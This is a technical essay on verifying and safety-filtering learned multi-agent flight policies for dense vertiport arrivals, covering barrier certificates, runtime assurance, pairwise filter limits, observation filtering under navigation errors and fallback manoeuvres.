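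This argument does not apply to the trained policy, because the turn it commands depends on every neighbour in the airspace. A proof about its behaviour with one neighbour does not cover its behaviour with 24. Developers could retrain it to observe only the aircraft ahead, as Chen, Evans and colleagues did for merging traffic, but it would then miss aircraft entering through a gate to the side.

### Replacing the network with something simpler

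Another approach is to copy the policy into a form that is easier to check. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) trains decision trees to imitate the policies of several cooperating agents, then verifies the trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, so a tool can check its branches one by one.

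The proof applies to the trees, so Farooq and Iqbal ran simulations to see whether it also held for the original networks. The results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That difference is small for most purposes, but it could amount to several violations per 1,000 trials. An operator could avoid the problem by flying the tree instead of the network, if the tree separated traffic well enough. Farooq and Iqbal's agents also exchange messages, and the easiest messages to verify came from a fixed set of symbols. The vertiport aircraft send no messages, and a tree would have to approximate their continuous turns in steps.

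### Learning a certificate and then checking it

A certificate is a function B of the state that proves safety without following the flight step by step. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or more now, it is still zero or more one step later.

The third condition applies again at each step, so a flight that starts safely can never reach an unsafe state, however long it lasts. Suppose a controller can change an aircraft's gap to the one ahead by up to 5 metres each second, the gap must never fall below 100 metres, and every flight starts with a gap of at least 150 metres. The function B = gap − 100 meets the first two conditions. For the third, a tool has to check only gaps between 100 and 105 metres, because a larger gap cannot fall below 100 within one second. At 103 metres, for instance,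 it must prove that the controller never closes the gap by more than 3 metres in the next second.

Nobody can write B down by hand for realistic aircraft, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Functions like B are called barrier functions, and aircraft can also use them in flight to restrict their actions. Choi and colleagues caution that learned barrier functions come without a firm guarantee, so the three conditions need to be checked after training. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 12 queries about learned certificates, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

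Those tasks had between two and six state variables. The arrival problem has eight variables with two aircraft and 100 with 25. Marzari and colleagues also observe that learned certificates move the burden of verification without removing it. Some researchers train certificates that use only what each agent observes nearby, which limits the number of variables. However, according to Choi and colleagues, that work does not explicitly examine how the certificate performs with several neighbours at once.

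A certificate of this form also covers only separation or containment. An aircraft that circles forever can satisfy it, so timely landing needs a different proof, for example that some quantity keeps decreasing until the aircraft lands.

### Estimates in place of proofs

When a proof is infeasible, a tool can estimate how often a policy fails. For recurrent policies, Marzari and Marchesini fix one observation, sample the memories that could realistically accompany it, and estimate what share of them lead to an unwanted action, within a chosen margin of error and at a chosen confidence level. This estimate is more informative than a verdict of "unsafe", which could describe both a policy that fails for 1% of its possible memories and one that fails for 40%.

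When several agents cooperate, the method checks each one separately and reports the worst result. It would therefore approve two aircraft turning towards the same side if each turn were acceptable on its own.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) comes closer to what an arrival system needs. It jointly analyses several agents with recurrent networks and can prove properties over unlimited time, such as whether an agent always stays in a safe region, or reaches its target and remains there. Separation and landing requirements can both be expressed this way. A proof for a full vertiport would still have to handle the 100 state variables, and Marzari and colleagues listed multi-agent systems among the open challenges in 2026.

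The strongest results for large groups come from rules that people designed to be provable. *Probabilistic Verification of a Decentralized Policy for Conflict Resolution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pallottino et al., 2006) covers vehicles that, like the vertiport drones, cannot stop and have a limited turning rate. Each vehicle reserves the circle it would fly if it turned as tightly as possible, and it may move that circle only where it will not overlap anyone else's. If the circles do not overlap at the start, no two vehicles can collide, however many there are, because each can stay in its own circle indefinitely without help from the others. It was too complex to prove that every vehicle eventually reaches its destination, so Pallottino and colleagues tested this on random samples, which gives a statistical bound instead of a guarantee.

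Such a rule takes up a lot of space. At 13 metres per second, the tightest circle a vertiport drone can fly has a radius of 149 metres, so keeping aircraft on neighbouring circles 100 metres apart requires the centres to be at least 398 metres apart. Only about ten such circles fit between the landing zone and the edge of the airspace. The learned policy handled about 25 aircraft in the same ring, but occasionally let two come within 10 metres of each other.

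## Can a safety filter in flight make up for an unverified policy?

Runtime assurance is meant to combine the provable safety of reserved circles with the tighter spacing of a learned policy. The policy flies the aircraft, and a simpler, verifiable component changes or replaces any unsafe command.

### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run time assurance. The system worked without a model of the pilot because it needed only a reliable way to tell when the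 aircraft was about to hit the ground and a manoeuvre that would prevent it.

A neural network can take the pilot's place. The filter checks the aircraft's state and the command, so the network's internal structure doesn't matter, and an operator that retrains its network does not have to verify the filter again.

A safety filter can make up for an unverified policy, but the filter itself then has to meet the safety requirement. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard, accepts runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. It also requires the runtime assurance components to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment assigns them. If a filter failure could let two air taxis collide, that would presumably be level A.

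It is difficult to choose when the filter should step in. Two aircraft 101 metres apart satisfy a 100-metre minimum, but if they are flying straight at each other, no manoeuvre can prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the aircraft can keep meeting it. The filter must act before the aircraft leave the safe set, but acting much earlier blocks harmless manoeuvres. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing designs are known to be too cautious and can still, in principle, allow violations.

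### A barrier between two aircraft

A control barrier function is a barrier function that a filter uses in flight, allowing only actions that keep it from becoming negative. For separation, start with

y = distance² − minimum distance²

which is positive when the aircraft are far enough apart and zero at the limit. Let y′ be the rate at which y changes. The filter allows only actions that maintain

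y + (a/2) y′ ≥ 0

where a, in seconds, is the weight on the closing rate. Rearranging gives y′ ≥ −(2/a) y, so y can never shrink faster than in proportion to what is left of it. With a at 5 seconds, it can lose at most 40% of its current value per second. As y approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If y starts positive, it therefore stays positive.

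In terms of speed, the condition limits how fast two aircraft may approach each other at each distance. With a minimum of 100 metres and a at 5 seconds, the limits are:

| Distance apart | Highest closing speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 300 m | 53 m/s |
| 200 m | 30 m/s |
| 150 m | 17 m/s |
| 120 m | 7 m/s |
| 100 m | 0 m/s |

This proof assumes that the aircraft can always slow its approach as much as the condition requires. Aircraft at Waltz and colleagues' vertiport often cannot. Suppose two of them meet head-on at 13 metres per second each. The condition allows their closing speed of 26 metres per second until they are 184 metres apart. But even if both turn right at the maximum five degrees per second, they must start turning when they are at least 264 metres apart to pass with 100 metres between them. If they are still head-on at 200 metres, the condition holds but a breach is unavoidable.

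A larger weight would make the filter act earlier. In this encounter, a weight of 8.7 seconds would move the boundary to 264 metres, but other speeds and angles would need different values. A valid barrier must account for the aircraft's turning limits in every encounter.

### One step of the filter

Computers apply the condition in steps. Zongo and Wei use the barrier

h = distance² − minimum distance² − a × distance × closing speed

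which is the same expression as above, and require

h one second from now ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

Here γ is a decay limit between 0 and 1, not the discount factor used in training. If γ is 0.2, h may lose at most a fifth of its value each second.

Suppose two delivery drones are head-on, 300 metres apart, each flying at 20 metres per second. The minimum is 100 metres and a is 5 seconds. The barrier is now

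300² − 100² − 5 × 300 × 40 = 20,000

so it must be at least 16,000 one second later. The drone can change its speed by 2.57 metres per second or leave it alone, and the filter assumes that the other drone holds its speed.

| Action | Distance after 1 s | Closing speed | Barrier after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 257.4 m | 42.6 m/s | about 1,500 |
| Hold speed | 260.0 m | 40.0 m/s | 5,600 |
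| Slow down | 262.6 m | 37.4 m/s | about 9,800 |

None of the three reaches 16,000. The filter then selects the action with the highest value, slowing down, but the guarantee no longer applies. Even if both drones slowed down, the barrier would be only about 14,100. At these speeds, slowing down would have satisfied the condition only if the drones had been at least 437 metres apart.

A filter of this kind would suit the vertiport policy even less, because that policy can only turn the aircraft. If two vertiport aircraft are flying head-on towards each other, 300 metres apart, one second of turning at the maximum rate raises the next barrier value from roughly 29,500 to 29,600, but the required value is 32,800. A turn takes many seconds to move an aircraft out of the way, so a check that looks one second ahead captures little of its effect.

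### Computing the barrier from the manoeuvres available

Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the barrier from what the aircraft can do. For every possible encounter between two air taxis, they compute V, the closest the pair will come if both manoeuvre to stay as far apart as possible. The barrier is V minus the required separation, so an encounter is safe if the barrier is zero or more. Because V depends on how the aircraft can manoeuvre, the barrier already includes the time they need to turn.

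Five numbers describe an encounter: the other aircraft's relative position (two coordinates), its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. Computing V for the whole range of these numbers took less than an hour on one graphics processor and is done before flight. In flight, the filter searches for the pair of actions that satisfies the barrier condition and is closest to the pair the two policies proposed. Each aircraft solves this problem separately and carries out its own action from the resulting pair.

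The halves are compatible only if both aircraft solve the same problem, so each has to know what the other's policy proposed. Non-communicating aircraft don't share this. With parameter sharing, an aircraft could estimate it by running its own copy of the network from its neighbour's position, but position errors or a different company's network would make the estimate wrong.

A second version of the filter handles non-cooperative aircraft, which cannot be relied on to help avoid a collision. It uses V_worst, the closest the pair will come if the other aircraft does everything it can to cause a breach. This version does not depend on the other aircraft's software, but it has to keep the two aircraft much farther apart.

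### Three aircraft and a leaky corner

In one simulated encounter, Choi and colleagues placed two air taxis close to the limit of what V allows, and the filters kept them apart. When they added a third, the aircraft lost separation, although each pair was safe when considered alone and all three were taking avoiding action.

Each pairwise calculation assumes the two aircraft are free to manoeuvre to avoid each other. If the first aircraft can avoid the second only by turning right, and the third only by turning left, it cannot avoid both. Such a state, called a leaky corner, lies inside every pairwise safe set but outside the true safe set for the group.

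Finding the leaky corners exactly would require repeating the calculation for all the aircraft together. Three air taxis need nine variables instead of five, and each further aircraft adds four, so the calculation soon becomes infeasible, as does verifying the network.

Another approach is to make the constraints less likely to contradict each other. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, add a condition that does this and report far fewer cases without a solution in dense drone traffic. But their method also uses slack variables, which let the software break a constraint, with a penalty, when it cannot satisfy them all. The drone can then keep flying when its constraints conflict, but this does not make the situation safe.

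### Keeping out of the corner

Choi and colleagues instead train the policy to avoid having more than one other aircraft within a set conflict range at once. Their system, Layered Safe MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning), combines this policy with a prioritisation module and a safety filter. If several aircraft do come within range, the module selects the one with the lowest barrier value, and the filter adjusts the policy's action to avoid it.

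The conflict range is the distance beyond which no other aircraft, however it flies, can force a breach of the required separation. For air taxis that must stay at least 671 metres apart, the conflict range is 1.4 kilometres.

The mathematical basis is their Proposition 1. It applies to an aircraft i when

- V is at least the required separation for i and every neighbour;
- V_worst is below the required separation for at most one neighbour.

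If both conditions hold, there are actions that keep aircraft i separated from all its neighbours indefinitely. Aircraft i and the one close neighbour can avoid each other by cooperating. Each of the others is still far enough away that it can, on its own, stay clear of i whatever i does.

The proposition covers only pairs that include i. Two neighbours that both turn away from i may turn into each other's path, and the proof does not rule this out. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the general problem open.

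The conditions are hard to meet near a pad. If aircraft circle at equal intervals, each is equally far from the one ahead and the one behind, so both must stay outside the conflict range. With a range of 1.4 kilometres, ten air taxis need a circle with a radius of 2.3 kilometres, and 25 need one of 5.6 kilometres. The vertiport's airspace, scaled up for air taxis, has a radius of only 3.1 kilometres.

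### Training with the filter switched on

A filter that is active from the start of training can prevent a policy from exploring, so Choi and colleagues left it off for the first half of training. They then switched it on with a required separation of zero and gradually raised this to the full value, scaling the conflict range with it. The reward penalises the policy when more than one aircraft is inside the conflict range, and the penalty grows with how close they are and how fast they are approaching. A single aircraft incurs no penalty because the filter can handle one. The reward also has no direct penalty for losing separation.

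In 25 simulated episodes with eight drones, twice as many drones as in training, this system had no losses of separation and every drone reached its goal. By the rule of three, the true share of episodes with a loss of separation could still be as high as about one in eight. Under two other methods, one using a learned barrier and the other a simpler hand-designed one, drones lost separation in about 9% of the recorded data.

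Three real drones that had to pass through two shared waypoints finished in 12.95 seconds with a policy trained with the safety filter. With a policy trained without it, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter blocked one drone from its first waypoint during the flight and the drone had to go round again. At a vertiport, where every extra circuit drains the battery, a filter that maintains separation in this way could cause an aircraft to miss its landing deadline.

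The air taxi simulations required aircraft to stay at least 457 metres apart and used two busy traffic patterns over the San Francisco Bay Area. Each result is an average over 25 episodes.

| Traffic | Training | Mean travel time | Separation lost | Several aircraft in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 aircraft merging | No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| 8 aircraft merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
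| 8 aircraft merging | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both patterns. It more than halved the time aircraft spent too close together in the merge but barely changed it at the crossing, where 0.056% corresponds to about two seconds of lost separation per flight hour. Choi and colleagues present these runs as a hypothetical emergency in which central traffic control has failed, but the runs still show that a filter whose guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft can allow breaches in a group.

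### Correcting the observation instead of the action

All of these filters change the policy's command. Zongo and Wei compared that approach with changing what the policy observes. They tested a speed-control policy that had been trained on accurate positions. Each episode had about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes, with satellite navigation errors chosen to hide danger. At full strength, these errors could shift each position coordinate by 60 metres and each speed by 2 metres per second.

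Both filters begin by finding the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions and an assumed limit on their error. If the assumed limit is 70% of full strength, each drone may be 42 metres nearer than reported, so two drones that seem to be 300 metres apart along one coordinate axis may be only 216 metres apart. The action filter tests the policy's command against the barrier in this worst case and overrides it if necessary. The observation filter gives the policy the corrected positions and speeds and leaves its command unchanged.

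The action filter made no measurable difference at any assumed error limit. With an assumed error limit of 70%, the observation filter had the following effect on near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which the study counts when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

| Strength of the error | NMACs per episode, no filter | NMACs per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
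| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 35% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose, from 250 to 375 metres.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. An override partway through a sequence can prevent it from resolving the conflict. Their test of the closing-rate weight supports this explanation. Raising the weight makes the action filter intervene in more encounters, and with a weight of 20 seconds the action filter did worse than no filter. The observation filter worked about equally well with every weight from 1 to 20 seconds.

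With good navigation, though, the observation filter raised NMACs from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, or from two to eight over 100 episodes. If the filter had no effect, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. A real increase is still plausible, because the filter makes drones react to dangers that aren't there. If it is real, running the filter all the time is worthwhile only if navigation is degraded at least 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the size of the error. An operator could switch the filter on only when the receiver reports a problem, but a careful spoofing attack is designed to prevent such a report.

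The filter's performance also depends on the assumed error limit. With the limit set at 10% of full strength, the filter gave little protection once the real error reached 25%. Setting it at 100% caused more false alarms. Zongo and Wei suggest a limit of 70 to 100% among tall buildings and 40 to 50% in suburbs. They did not measure how much the extra caution delays flights.

Dense arrivals leave little room for such corrections. When 25 aircraft circle a pad at a radius of 500 metres, neighbours are about 125 metres apart. A correction of 84 metres would make the aircraft ahead and behind both appear 41 metres away. The policy would observe a permanent incident on two sides that no turn could resolve. Training probably never included this pattern, and an observation filter works only if the policy responds sensibly to the filtered observations.

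### How much the guarantee is worth

Zongo and Wei point out that action filtering can offer an explicit guarantee that does not depend on the policy, while observation filtering is only as safe as the policy. A regulator that requires proof might therefore prefer action filtering despite its weaker results.

That argument is sound in principle, but this guarantee has demanding conditions. The aircraft must start inside the safe set, an action that satisfies the barrier condition must always exist, the error limit must be correct, and the other aircraft must behave as the filter predicts. In the head-on example, no action satisfied the barrier condition. If the drones also allow for errors of 70%, the barrier value is about −9,600 at the start, so the encounter begins outside the safe set.

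Zongo and Wei report that the action filter almost always had a suitable action available, but this may not help much, because NMACs are rare relative to the number of decisions. At cruise speed, 65 drones flying 10 kilometres make about 32,500 decisions per episode, so 0.24 NMACs per episode is about one for every 135,000 decisions. The filter could have a valid action 99.99% of the time and still have none at the moments that lead to an NMAC.

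The observation filter doesn't meet aviation's requirements either. An episode contains roughly nine flight hours, so 0.02 NMACs per episode is about one every 450 flight hours.

The pairwise filter of Choi and colleagues is a stronger candidate for certification because its barrier accounts for what the aircraft can do. It would still need a traffic rule that ensures each aircraft has only one close neighbour at a time, and something other than the learned policy would have to enforce it. Zongo and Wei did not test their two filters together, though a design could correct the policy's observations and then check its command.

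### After the filter hands back control

When an override ends, the policy has to continue from a situation it did not create. This is a particular problem for recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one decision to the next. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that, like the vertiport aircraft, flies at constant speed and can only turn. The drone had to cross a small area containing ten moving intruders. Its view of the traffic and the destination was often interrupted, so it needed a memory of the whole flight, which an LSTM provided.

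The researchers flew each scenario twice with the same random events, once normally and once with another controller briefly taking over. They counted the flights that succeeded without the takeover but failed with it.

| Overrides in one flight | Total time overridden | Successful flights lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 s | 2 s | about 30% |
| Three of 1 s | 3 s | about 35% |
| Two of 1 s | 2 s | 37% |
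| One of 2 s | 2 s | 48% |

The length of the longest single override mattered more than the total time spent in override. Two seconds is long for this drone, which can turn 120 degrees in that time. A vertiport aircraft would need 24 seconds to turn as far.

Some of the harm comes from the drone being in a different place. To isolate the effect of memory, Conrad and colleagues took the memory from an interrupted flight and inserted it into the matching uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position unchanged. Collisions afterwards rose by 4.6%. The altered memory led to different turns, which led to different observations, which altered the memory further. Erasing the memory when control returned made matters worse, because it also removed the drone's information about the traffic.

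Giving the network information about overrides worked better. The researchers added two inputs, the action the policy last proposed and a flag showing whether another controller had replaced it, and trained the network with random overrides. In the best case, collisions after an override fell from 15% of flights to 4%, and lost successes fell from 23% to 7%. When a human operator chose when to take over, the standard network lost about 65% of otherwise successful flights and the three new designs lost 21 to 25%, though only one operator took part.

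The vertiport policy is less exposed because it uses only its latest three observations. Three seconds after it regains control, none of them date from the override. Giving the policy a longer memory, for example to detect a slow drift in reported positions, would make it more vulnerable.

An override still displaces the aircraft and may leave it pointing against the flow around the pad. This will appear in its three observations, but its training may not have covered it. Its neighbours learned to fly among aircraft that all run the same network, and an overridden aircraft briefly behaves as if it ran a different one. If they turn sharply in response, their own filters may override them too, and the disturbance could spread around the circle. Conrad and colleagues tested one drone among intruders that did not react to it, and left groups of learning aircraft to future work.

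A filter can at least avoid handing back control too soon. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, requires the backup controller to bring a drone to a state well inside the safe region before the untrusted controller resumes. For the vertiport, the conditions for resuming could include a heading that matches the traffic flow and a minimum distance from other aircraft.

### What an aircraft near a full pad can fall back on

 

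Many filters rely on a backup manoeuvre that is known to be safe. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. Their software repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. The state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would break no limit and end in a condition the aircraft can maintain, such as level flight. As the safety margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the backup command until it fully replaces the pilot's. The aircraft stayed within its limits in every test, even when the pilot tried to break them. The limits covered acceleration, altitude and a geographic boundary, but not distance from other aircraft.

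A condition that an aircraft can maintain is hard to find near a pad. Hobbs and colleagues give two standard choices, coming to rest for a vertical take-off aircraft and circling for a fixed-wing aircraft.

To stop in the air, an aircraft must hover. The design study *Future Pathways for eVTOLs* (2024) sizes its aircraft for a total of 60 seconds of hover per trip. An aircraft that hovered while one other aircraft landed would use all 60 seconds and have only its reserve left for its own landing. The vertiport simulation does not allow any hovering.

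Only about ten separate holding circles fit in the vertiport's airspace, so 25 aircraft could not all circle at once. One aircraft with a fault could use a reserved circle, but a satellite navigation failure could affect all 25 together. The aircraft also could not keep flying around the pad without steering around each other, because their speeds differ. If neighbours are 125 metres apart, an aircraft flying at 16 metres per second comes within 100 metres of one ahead flying at 10 metres per second in about four seconds.

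Leaving may be the better fallback. If evenly spaced aircraft circling at the same speed all turn outwards together, the gaps between them only grow. At 13 metres per second, they cross the 800-metre boundary in about half a minute. Different speeds would complicate this, and new arrivals would have to stay clear of the gates. The manoeuvre would still need verifying for realistic traffic, but it is much simpler than the trained policy.

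Even then, the aircraft are safe only for as long as their batteries last. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose safety limit includes fuel and whose backup is an orbit that needs no thrust. An aircraft has no equivalent, so its only lasting safe state is on the ground. If a disabled aircraft blocks the pad while 25 others are waiting, landing them all at another pad that can take one every 90 seconds would take more than 37 minutes. With 20 minutes of energy each, they would need at least two free pads close by.
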